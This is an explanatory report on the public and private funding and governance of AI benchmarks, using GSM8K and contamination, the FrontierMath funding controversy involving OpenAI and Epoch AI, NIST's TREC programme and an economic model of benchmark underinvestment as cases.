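# Public funding and governance of benchmarks and evaluations for general-purpose AI

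## What benchmarks and evaluations are, and who pays for them

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Its developer, its buyers and any government that wants to regulate it have to test such a model to find out what it can and cannot do. The most common test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare models.

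Benchmarks started as research tools but now matter well outside research. Aspen Digital's *Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025) argues that they define what counts as progress in AI, and so steer developers towards some abilities and away from others. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single benchmark. The review also lists where the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks, including in the rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". Because scores can affect a company's legal obligations, people outside the field have reason to ask who wrote and paid for the tests.

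### A worked example

GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) is a benchmark whose questions anyone can check by hand. OpenAI released it with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues. The task is to solve word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and each problem is a test item. In one item, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model must work out how many each person eats. Four times 24 is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6.

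*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reports that paid contractors wrote these problems, other contractors solved them, and a problem entered the collection only if the two answers matched. This produced about 8,500 problems. OpenAI set aside 7,500 for training models and kept about 1,000 for the test. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems had serious errors.

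The score depends only on the final answer. The model writes out a solution, and a program picks out the last number and marks the item correct if it matches the answer key. A model that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning gets the point, and one that reasons well but makes a mistake at the end does not. If a model gets 870 of 1,000 items right, its published score is 87%.

A benchmark score depends on the tester's procedure as well as the model. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) used a variant of GSM8K with better rules for finding the answer in a long response. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) raised the limit on response length because the standard setting cut some models off before they had finished. They also gave every model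 the same style of prompt, and warned that their scores could therefore be lower than those developers report.

A benchmark score is also an estimate. A score of 95% on 1,000 items has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points from sampling alone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has proposed a statistical method that often estimates this uncertainty more precisely, and has tried it on 22 leading models.

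### Saturation and contamination

GSM8K was hard for models in 2021. Using what they called a naive extrapolation from their results, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model with ordinary training on GSM8K problems would need about 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 80%. That is more than 50,000 times as many as in the largest model they used. Zhang and colleagues note that top models scored above 95% by June 2024.

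A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. If one model scores 96% on a 1,000-item benchmark and another scores 97%, the ten-item gap could easily be luck, and up to 20 of the items may be faulty. A saturated benchmark can still be useful for comparing weaker models, and researchers were still using GSM8K in May 2026 to compare smaller open models.

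A model can also score highly because it saw the questions during training. OpenAI put GSM8K online, and developers train their models on huge amounts of text from the internet. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. For example, a model that can solve 80% of the problems and has memorised the answers to half of the rest will score 90%.

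Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tried to measure the effect. They commissioned 1,205 new problems that no model could have seen, written in the style of GSM8K, and called the set GSM1k. To check that the two sets matched, they showed annotators four old problems and one new one. The annotators picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Under a time limit, people solved about as many new problems as old ones. So if a model did clearly worse on the new set, harder problems were unlikely to be the reason.

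Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to drop more, which points to partial memorisation. But the most capable models hardly dropped, and even Phi-2, a small model that fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. This suggests that contamination had inflated some scores without making them meaningless.

The usual defence is item secrecy, which means keeping test questions private so that models cannot be trained on them. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k for this reason, and promised to release it by June 2025 at the latest. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for errors. Testers can partly make up for this through procedural openness, which means publishing who made a test, who paid, what it covers, how the scoring works and what follows from a result. A tester can be largely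 open about procedure and still keep most questions private, as the GSM1k team did when it published its instructions to problem writers, its checking process and 50 sample items but withheld the rest.

### What a score is evidence of

A high score on GSM8K shows that a model can solve short word problems with whole-number answers. Whether it shows "mathematical reasoning", as people often say, depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures what it is said to measure. Using new or secret test items does not settle that question. Audits have found that many benchmarks offer weak evidence of construct validity.

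*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, warns that the decision to automate favours qualities that a machine can easily score. A machine can easily check arithmetic, for example, but not whether advice to a frightened patient is good.

Benchmarks are only one part of evaluation, which covers any structured test of a model. Experts may probe a model for dangerous abilities, or attack it to find weaknesses (red teaming). Researchers may also run trials with users, to see whether people do a task better with the model than with an internet search. Usage of these terms varies widely. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science applies "evaluation" to a single set of tasks, and notes that others call that a benchmark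 and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) describes a deeper disagreement, between a narrow view of evaluation that covers only the model and its outputs and a broad one that includes its effects on users and society. Broad evaluation costs more because it requires studying people as well as running software.

### Where the money comes from

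Developers pay for much of this work, either by building tests themselves, as OpenAI did with GSM8K, or by buying testing from others. The largest seller to publish a figure may be Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualised revenue had passed $100 million. Customers pay by use, so this figure projects a recent pace over a full year and does not guarantee a year's income. The money comes from a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of model performance, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). The analyses draw on the public's votes, which number more than 82 million.

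People disagree about how funding from AI companies affects the organisations that test their models. Angelopoulos describes Arena as a free, independent platform that its users help to sustain. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, argue that small organisations have an inherent conflict of interest when they depend on the companies they assess. They cite research on financial auditors, whose findings drifted towards what management wanted, but do not show that the same has happened in AI testing.

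Philanthropy is the second source. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit whose work includes building benchmarks, lists on its *Funders* page an October 2026 grant of $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving. The grant is for general support, so only part of it will go to benchmarks. The same funder, under its earlier name Open Philanthropy, gave $25 million through a call for benchmarks of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). The call closed in July 2024. Koivula and Tlaie think philanthropic money has filled a gap but is too unpredictable to support a whole field.

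Governments pay for institutes that test models, for contracts with outside experts and for work on methods. The European AI Office, which helps to enforce the AI Act, has a contract with METR for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system. METR is a third-party evaluator, an organisation that tests models and is neither their developer nor a government body. It describes the contract as a small part of its income. Most of the rest comes from donors. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but developers give it a significant amount of free access to models.

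An economic argument for a larger public share of funding is that benchmarks anyone can download are close to public goods, which private buyers tend to undersupply. Many people can use such a benchmark at once, and it is hard to exclude those who don't pay.

### Paying for a test and controlling it

Public funding means that a government pays for a test. Public governance means that a public body decides what the test covers, how testers run it, or what follows from the result. The two often occur together, but a test can have one without the other.

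The body that pays for a benchmark does not have to control it. If a ministry had paid the contractors who wrote GSM8K but left every choice about the problems to OpenAI, the benchmark would have been publicly funded but privately controlled. Many research grants work roughly this way, with the state paying and the researchers deciding what to build. A driving test can work the other way round, with the learner paying the fee and the state setting the test and deciding who passes.

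The AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, largely at their own expense. Such requirements can give governments more or less control over the evaluations. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained in 2024 that the policy proposals of the time let companies choose which evaluations to run. A government that requires testing but lets the developer choose the test ensures little more than that some testing takes place. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further, as Koivula and Tlaie point out, because it sets out situations in which a developer must use an independent assessor.

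Governments can also try to shape tests through voluntary guidance. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, published draft guidance on how to choose, run and report benchmarks. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Public money paid for writing the guidance, but private testers don't have to follow it.

The distinction between who pays for testing and who sets its agenda matters because complaints about testing often concern only one of them. For example, the fear that evaluators go easy on their clients is about money, while the complaint that benchmarks neglect hunger or clean water is about who decides what to test. Government funding would not by itself change who makes that decision.

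### Five questions for comparing cases

Testing arrangements can be compared by who pays, who chooses what the test measures, who builds and holds the items, who sees the results, and who can challenge them. These can be five different parties.

An account of who supports a tester has to include non-monetary contributions, such as the free access to models that METR receives or the votes that Arena's visitors cast. Otherwise it leaves out some of the people the tester depends on.

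Values shape a benchmark most plainly through the choice of subject. Cobbe and colleagues picked school mathematics because it was difficult but not hopeless for the models of 2021, which is a researcher's reason. Aspen Digital, with support from the Rockefeller Foundation, started instead from surveys of what the public considers urgent. It settled on food security, the subject of only 3.6% of the more than 13,000 AI projects in a database on the UN's development goals, and plans to design benchmarks for it with experts in the field. Either choice could arguably serve the public interest, meaning the interests of the people a system affects, as distinct from those of its developer, its buyers or the government of the day. People disagree about what those interests are, and a poll is only one way of finding out.

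The people who write a benchmark's questions may not be the ones who hold them. Contractors wrote GSM8K, and OpenAI then released it for free. Whoever holds a secret test decides which models are tested on it, but may still be unable to keep it fully secret. To test models that run only on their developers' computers, Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k's questions to those developers. They believed that companies do not usually train on such material, and kept a few extra problems in reserve in case they were wrong.

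An evaluator may share more of its results with some people than with others. Arena publishes its ranking but sells the detailed analysis to developers and businesses, so a developer that pays can learn more about why its model lost than the people who voted can.

Scale AI could check GSM8K without anyone's permission because the items were public. Tests that governments run or require also raise the issue of democratic accountability, which is the public's ability, through legislatures, courts or open procedures, to learn what officials have decided and to have it changed. In a modest example, CAISI invited anyone to email comments on its draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, until March 31, 2026. CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments, though they might be subject to public disclosure.

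## FrontierMath: a benchmark paid for by a developer it tested

By autumn 2024, grade-school problems no longer distinguished the leading models, and Epoch AI was building a much harder mathematics test. In September it hired Elliot Glazer, a recent mathematics PhD, to work on the project, Scientific American reported. It announced the test, FrontierMath, in November. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. The easiest are at undergraduate level, but a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and the hardest take days.

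As with GSM8K, only the final answer counts. The model can reason at length and run code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. Epoch kept almost all the problems secret. At launch, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the organisation approached several potential funders before OpenAI provided the money and some technical expertise. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot. Epoch's list of funders does not include the amount OpenAI contributed. One outsider used Epoch's job advertisements, which offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, to guess that the total cost was $400,000 to $2 million. The outsider assumed about 1,000 problems, but OpenAI commissioned 300, so the actual cost may well be lower.

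### How the funding became known

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that the model had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. The same day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions of the paper had not mentioned OpenAI. The new sentence did not mention money or that OpenAI had access to the problems.

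Few people noticed OpenAI's funding until January 2025, when a post on the internet forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about it. To protect the test, the mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements and Epoch had told them to keep the problems out of email and online editors, even though the answers were going to OpenAI.

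Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments, and Epoch then published a fuller statement. Others were angrier with OpenAI, including Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the company, who called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" in an interview with Fortune (Meyer, 2025).

### What OpenAI got for its money

OpenAI owns the 300 problems. Under the terms Epoch AI described, OpenAI receives all the problem statements and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it asked for before the November launch and got shortly before the o3 announcement.

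Some of the safeguards were weaker than they first sounded. Besiroglu said OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only a "verbal agreement". He also described the held-out set as if it already existed, but Glazer wrote that Epoch was "currently developing" it. Glazer added that Epoch could not vouch for o3's score until it had tested the model independently.

Besiroglu wrote that the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing its funding source. Epoch later said the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Both accounts can be true if Epoch could mention a company but not name it, and Besiroglu said Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that much. Epoch was therefore responsible for not telling the rest, and it accepted the blame for that.

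### Three complaints and the evidence for them

Critics complained that Epoch and OpenAI hid the funding, that OpenAI had access to problems its rivals could not see, and that OpenAI might have trained o3 on those problems. The evidence is much stronger for some of these complaints than for others.

Epoch admitted that it had hidden the funding. Concealing it harmed the mathematicians most directly, because some of them might have refused to write problems for OpenAI's use. It also misled people who read about o3's score and assumed that no developer had seen the FrontierMath test.

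The unequal access is also undisputed. Commenters on LessWrong explained why it could matter even if OpenAI kept its promise not to train on the problems. Without training on them, a developer that holds the questions can still test small experimental models and half-trained versions of large ones on them as often as it likes, and keep whatever changes raise the score. A rival that has to ask Epoch to test its finished model learns much less.

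There is no evidence that OpenAI used the problems in this way for o3. One of its researchers denied it, writing that the company downloaded FrontierMath only long after fixing the model's training data. The dates make this plausible, since Epoch was still collecting problems that autumn. But the denial covers only o3 and its predecessor o1. Some people doubted that the access was very useful, because OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write its own practice problems.

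The access let OpenAI run the test itself and announce a record before anyone else could check it. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Epoch had played no part in OpenAI's run and could only suggest that OpenAI had used better supporting software, more computing power or a different selection of problems (OpenAI used 180 and Epoch 290). The model had also changed. *Nobody's Perfect* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another benchmark, said the released o3 was smaller than the version it had tested before release. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. OpenAI had therefore not invented its higher score, but customers could not buy a model that performed as well as OpenAI had advertised.

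The evidence for training on the problems is the weakest. If the released o3 had memorised many of the solutions OpenAI held, it should have scored far more than 10%. Later models offer a better check, because Epoch can compare their scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with their scores on the rest. It can do this for the original 300 problems, known as Tiers 1–3, and for 50 harder ones that OpenAI commissioned afterwards, known as Tier 4. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give these results, which leave out the few problems that Epoch has made public:

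| OpenAI model and problem set | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 problems | 50% of 20 problems |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |

Memorisation would raise the scores in the middle column. On Tier 4, the models instead did better on the problems OpenAI had not been given. On Tiers 1–3, the ten-point gap is in the direction memorisation would produce, but it is small enough to be chance. That comparison is also less reliable, because OpenAI has the statements of all the Tiers 1–3 problems and could in principle have worked out the solutions it was not given.

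None of this directly tests the version of o3 that OpenAI showed in December 2024. Montti reported in Search Engine Journal that Glazer had promised an "airtight" evaluation of o3 on problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch's April result is not such an evaluation, because OpenAI had access to most of the 290 problems.

Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that conduct like this "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That is too strong for FrontierMath's scores, which have held up where Epoch could check them. It is fairer as a comment on trust, because in January 2025 outsiders had no way to tell whether a score was honest and had just learned that the tester had kept something from them.

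### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish both. It has largely kept the promise to publish. Epoch states on FrontierMath's results pages that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and Our World in Data, a widely used statistics site, repeats the funding notice beside its own version of the scores. Epoch also disclosed that xAI, another developer, had paid it to test the Grok 4 model, and added that it had signed no non-disclosure agreement and would publish the result regardless of the outcome. However, Epoch gives exact sums for most of its donations but lists its work for AI companies without amounts.

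The access terms improved too. Epoch had withheld only some solutions to the first 300 problems, but for Tier 4 it withheld both the statements and solutions of 20 problems from OpenAI. OpenAI still has exclusive access to the other 28 private Tier 4 problems.

OpenAI's rivals can now get a fair test without seeing any of the problems. When Google DeepMind wanted a Tier 4 score for a research system, Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers could not watch. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48, a record at the time. Google DeepMind is listed among Epoch's clients for this evaluation. Even so, as with GSM1k, the company that hosts a model could in theory keep the questions. For example, Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro through the ordinary ChatGPT website. For data security, it ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on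 another firm's servers.

### Errors and saturation

FrontierMath also had errors unrelated to its funding. In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version, released on June 12, fixed 135 problems and dropped 12 more, together 42% of the benchmark. Secrecy had probably helped the errors go unnoticed, since only 12 problems were public. OpenAI appears among Epoch's clients for a FrontierMath data audit in the same year, so it seems to have paid for the repair as well as the benchmark.

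Rankings changed little on the corrected version, but all scores rose. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Its developer, Anthropic, has no access to the private problems, so by then a company did not need OpenAI's privileged access to score well.

In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% on Tier 4 for the company's next model and described the test as saturated. That is 40 of the 41 private problems left in the tier. OpenAI had been given at most 28 of those, so memorised solutions alone cannot explain the score. Less than two years earlier, the benchmark had been nearly impossible for AI models.

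Epoch has since designed its mathematics tests differently. FrontierMath: Open Problems, which started with a grant from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, asks models to solve problems that no human has solved, so there are no solutions to leak. Epoch owns the benchmark and sells the answer-checking programs to any buyer, although Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* notes that OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026. Epoch also published all 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, along with the code for running the test (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra solved two of them and the other four models solved none. Unsolved problems can be public only until somebody publishes a solution, because later models can learn it.

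### Whether the case supports public funding

A developer paid for FrontierMath, received most of the answers and announced a record that others could not check. Most of what went wrong was in the contract, and Epoch could have signed a better one with the same client, so the case is a weaker argument for government money than it looks.

A disclosure rule would have dealt with the secrecy at very little cost. It would require benchmark builders to disclose who funds them and who can see the data, first to contributors and then to the public at launch. Besiroglu wrote afterwards that Epoch should have made openness with its contributors non-negotiable. That is hard for a small nonprofit that needs the money, but easier if every other tester has to insist on it too. A journal, a conference or a government could impose such a rule without paying for any benchmark problems.

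Disclosure is only a partial remedy. OpenAI's access was widely known after January 2025, but OpenAI still had it. Readers who know about a conflict of interest still don't know how much to discount the score. A large enough held-out set can give them an estimate. The two sets compared here had only 20 and 28 problems, so even GPT-5.4 Pro's 30-point gap between them was not statistically significant.

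A held-out set also cannot remove the advantage of having good practice material. If OpenAI used the problems it had to find better training methods, its models would improve on the hidden problems too. The score would be accurate, but the competition would still be unfair. Equal access would fix this, either by giving the problems to no developer or by offering them to all on the same terms, as Epoch now does with its checking programs. Private money could fund either arrangement, but a developer may be less willing to pay for a test that helps its rivals just as much.

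Private funding also produced FrontierMath quickly. Epoch announced the benchmark about two months after hiring Glazer, and it was hard enough to separate the best models for well over a year. The haste may have contributed to the errors, though problems this difficult are easy to get wrong at any speed. No government tried to build a similar test, so it is unclear whether a publicly funded one would have taken longer or been made more carefully.

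The stronger argument for public funding is that whoever pays for a benchmark influences what it tests. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a difficult mathematics test, and when models began to solve the first 300 problems, it was already paying for harder ones. Better contract terms would have made the test fairer, but it would still have covered only mathematics. Tests of things that developers have little reason to measure need another source of money, such as a government or a philanthropist.

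## NIST's text retrieval tests and the argument that benchmarks are a public good

The US government funded shared tests of software long before general-purpose AI models existed. In 1992 NIST started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly competition between information retrieval systems, which find the documents that match a query. Library catalogues and web search engines rely on such systems. TREC is a useful precedent for public funding because economists have estimated the benefits of the spending. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme for AI models that resembles TREC in several ways.

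### How TREC works

To test a search system, researchers need a collection of documents, a set of queries, and a list of the documents relevant to each query. Cyril Cleverdon tested systems this way at Cranfield, a British college, in the late 1950s, as Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) recount in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*. NIST commissioned their study from RTI International, a nonprofit research institute.

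Cleverdon's collection had only 100 documents, and decades later, before TREC, the largest in common use still had about 12,000. Companies doubted that methods tested on so few documents would work on their own databases. In the late 1980s Gerard Salton, a pioneer of automated search, urged the online service DIALOG to adopt some of his techniques. DIALOG was reluctant because nobody had evaluated them on a large collection.

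Large collections are expensive partly because people have to decide which documents are relevant. With 750,000 documents, a person judging one a minute around the clock would need about 17 months to finish a single query. In the 1970s Karen Spärck Jones, a Cambridge computer scientist, proposed a shortcut she called pooling. Many different systems run the same query, and people judge only the top 100 documents from each. If 25 systems take part, the assessors read at most 2,500 documents per query, and fewer if the lists overlap. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant, which is slightly unfair to later systems because they get no credit for finding a relevant document that all the earlier ones missed.

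Spärck Jones never found the money to build a large collection. TREC used her method about 17 years later with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA had asked Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, to build a collection for one of its own programmes, and she persuaded the agency to share the collection with other researchers and pay for a workshop. The collection had about 750,000 documents. Twenty-five organisations took part in the first TREC, and 117 in 2005.

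Rowe and colleagues describe the yearly cycle as it stood in 2010. Each November researchers, mostly from universities, proposed new "tracks" on subjects such as spam or genomics, and a NIST committee chose among them in December. Participants received the documents around March and the queries in May or June. They had six to eight weeks to send results, which left little time to adjust their systems to the queries. Assessors, many of them former intelligence analysts, judged the pooled documents. In November the participants met at NIST to discuss what had worked and what had failed.

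Many tracks scored systems by mean average precision, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of a system's list. Suppose a query has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and fourth. Precision, the share of results so far that are relevant, is 1 at the first result and 0.5 at the fourth. The average precision for that query is 0.75, and the system's overall score is the mean of these averages across all queries.

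A few months after each workshop, NIST released the queries and relevance judgments to everyone. Outsiders could also get the documents, sometimes for a fee, so they could rerun a test or dispute a judgment. TREC kept the competition fair by using new queries each year, so it did not need to keep the old ones secret.

### What TREC cost and what its users said it was worth

TREC cost $29.0 million from 1991 to 2009, in 2009 dollars. NIST paid $11.2 million and DARPA $5.9 million. Other government agencies, including the National Security Agency and the CIA, paid $10.1 million, and universities and other outside organisations covered the remaining $1.9 million. One sentence in RTI's study gives the total as $41.7 million, but its tables add up to $29.0 million. Link, Rowe and Wood (2011), three of the study's four authors, later gave a figure of about $29 million for public support.

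The benefits were harder to measure because TREC's services had no market price. RTI surveyed researchers about what TREC had been worth to their organisations, using a "bidding game". RTI proposed a sum, asked whether TREC had contributed at least that much, and then raised or lowered the sum until the answer changed.

The opening bid depended on the size of the organisation. Under RTI's formula, a company that had ten search researchers and had used TREC for ten years would first have been asked whether TREC had contributed at least $9.3 million. A "yes" would have led to a bid of $12.2 million, and a "no" to one of $5.7 million. The lowest bid would have been $2 million, although a respondent who rejected that could name a smaller sum.

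RTI used the answers of 93 people at US organisations. It then scaled the results up to include organisations that had not replied, in proportion to their research spending. To compare money spent and gained in different years, it discounted both at 7% a year.

| | Organisations that replied | Scaled up to the whole US field |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits, 1992–2009 | $105.1 million | $153.0 million |
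| Benefits after discounting | $53.3 million | $80.7 million |
| Costs after discounting | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | $3.35 | $5.07 |

These returns are informed guesses by people who mostly liked TREC. RTI recruited them partly through TREC's mailing list and told them that the most important reason to take part was to help TREC plan its future. It acknowledged that the sample was "somewhat biased" and that the opening bid in such a game can affect the answer. Someone who has just seen a figure of $9.3 million may well settle on a higher number than someone who was shown no figure.

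RTI also compared TREC with a world in which no similar programme existed for 18 years. If another agency would have started one in, say, 2000, some of the later benefits should not be credited to TREC. RTI excluded the time participants spent on the competition from the costs, reasoning that they would have spent it on research anyway.

On the other hand, RTI did not count any benefit to people who use search engines, a large omission that lowers its estimate of TREC's value. The researchers it surveyed credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. From this, RTI calculated that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching. It sensibly put no dollar value on those hours, since people with worse search engines might just have searched less.

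TREC would still have broken even if the true benefit were 70% below the lower estimate. That margin is comfortable, but a survey of satisfied users could be wrong by that much. Some other evidence also suggests that TREC was useful. Researchers ran successive versions of competing systems on the original 1992 documents and found that most had improved significantly by 1997. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told RTI that the early search engine Inktomi had used a formula from a TREC paper.

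Varian thought TREC had revived research on search, but that it had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s because its collections had not kept up with those that search companies used. The publicly funded test was far larger than its predecessors, but industry outgrew it within about ten years.

### Why good benchmarks may run short

Rowe and colleagues argue that companies had not built something like TREC because a company that pays for a shared collection also helps its rivals, and so can't capture enough of the benefit. The history partly fits this argument. A few researchers had large private collections before TREC, including one from the legal publisher Westlaw, but outsiders could not use them to check results.

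Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, make the same argument about AI benchmarks and turn it into a formal model. It starts by treating a score as a noisy signal of a model's true quality:

score = true quality + bias + (noise ÷ *B*)

Bias is anything that predictably pushes a score away from true quality, such as contamination. Esposito and Zhang call *B* the benchmark's validity. When *B* is high, random noise matters little. If *B* halves, the noise doubles, and the same gap between two models' scores is weaker evidence of which is better.

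Next, the model derives *B* from the individual test items. Each item contributes:

weight × closeness of its difficulty to the best models' ability × (1 − exposure)

The weight is how much the item counts towards the benchmark. Closeness is highest when an item is about as hard as the best models can manage. The GSM8K problem about Beth's cookies is now far too easy to separate leading models. FrontierMath's problems were too hard at launch, when every model failed nearly all of them. Exposure measures how familiar developers or their models are with the item, on a scale from 0 to 1. An item with an exposure of 0.5 contributes half as much as it would with no exposure.

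As models improve, a benchmark loses its value unless someone replaces its items with harder ones. The cost of replacing items therefore depends on how good the best models are. Esposito and Zhang assume that each step up in difficulty costs more than the one before, because fewer people can write such questions. Very few people, for example, can write a problem that takes a mathematician days. Hiring more ordinary question writers does not help much, since they mostly produce easy items.

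The last step is that a benchmark's producer spends less on it than would be best for society. The producer captures only a share, α (alpha), of the value a better benchmark creates, where α lies between 0 and 1. Buyers, regulators and rival developers get the rest. Society benefits from more spending until another dollar adds only a dollar of total value. The producer stops earlier, when another dollar adds only a dollar to the value it captures.

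An example with invented numbers, not taken from Esposito and Zhang's paper, shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that spending *I* dollars on a benchmark creates 20√*I* dollars of value. An extra dollar of spending then adds 10/√*I* dollars of value, which falls to one dollar at *I* = 100. At that point the benchmark creates $200 of value and costs $100, a net gain of $100. A producer with α = 0.3 gains only 3/√*I* dollars from an extra dollar of spending, so it stops at *I* = 9, where the benchmark creates $60 of value and the net gain is $51. The producer spends 9% of the ideal amount, and society misses out on almost half of the possible gain.

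### What underinvestment does not prove

The size of the problem depends on α, whose value Esposito and Zhang list as an open question. In the invented example, a producer with α = 0.9 spends 81 and society gains 99 out of a possible 100. Few people would set up a public agency to recover the last 1%. In the model, a producer who captures less than the full value always underinvests, but the loss may be too small to matter.

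Underinvestment also doesn't show that a government would do better. The model compares a real producer with an ideal planner who knows the value of every benchmark and always spends the right amount. Suppose a government agency picks less useful tests, so its spending creates only half as much value. If it spends 100, it creates value of 100 and society gains nothing. If it chooses the best budget for those tests, it spends 25 and society gains 25. Society gained more, 51, from the private producer that underspent. TREC is evidence that a public agency can run good tests cheaply, but it is only one case, and TREC fell behind in web search.

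The model also has only one producer, but AI benchmarks have several kinds of funder. A charity that cares about the whole public benefit would behave like the ideal planner until its budget ran out, and philanthropists already pay for some AI benchmarks. Public money can also displace private money. The producer in the example wants total spending of 9, whoever provides it, so if a government paid the first 9, the producer would pay nothing and the benchmark would be no better.

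Developers can keep some of a benchmark's benefit to themselves, as OpenAI did with its privileged access to FrontierMath. Such terms probably make a company more willing to pay, but they make the benchmark less useful to everyone else. Charging for access is a milder version of the same approach. RTI asked respondents to imagine that NIST had cancelled TREC and another organisation was selling the same services. Their answers put the value of one more year at $5.2 million to $7.0 million, against a cost of about $1.7 million. Subscriptions might therefore have covered the cost if the seller could exclude organisations that did not pay.

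The case for public money is stronger where α is close to zero, because a private producer then spends almost nothing. α may be that low for a test of how well models advise small farmers on their crops.

Esposito and Zhang's measure of validity does not capture the value of every such test, however. In their model, a benchmark is useful when it distinguishes between the best models. A government may instead want to know whether any model can do a particular dangerous thing. If they all fail, the test cannot rank them, but the result is still important. Conversely, a very difficult test of a trivial skill could rank models precisely but have poor construct validity for anything people care about.

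An extension of the model covers influence over what benchmarks contain. Companies have a reason to lobby for tests that favour their own strengths. Even without changing the scoring, they can influence which abilities a benchmark covers or when its owner retires it. The incentive grows as more depends on the score. Esposito and Zhang use this to argue for publicly funded testing institutes that are legally independent of the companies they test. But the same reasoning applies to government tests. If a company's right to sell a model depends on a public benchmark, the company has more reason to influence it than it would a research benchmark, so a public institute needs protection from lobbying as well as a budget.

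### The wage data and micro1

The model's assumption that difficult questions are increasingly expensive to write is based on data from micro1, a company that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI models. The data cover more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the most difficult quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

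That is reasonable evidence that one platform pays more for difficult expert work. It is weaker evidence about benchmarks, because the data cover AI training and evaluation tasks in general. It also doesn't show that costs must keep rising as models improve. Epoch AI built FrontierMath Erdős from 68 problems that mathematicians had already failed to solve, so nobody had to invent questions hard enough for the models, though most fields don't have a similar supply of ready-made problems.

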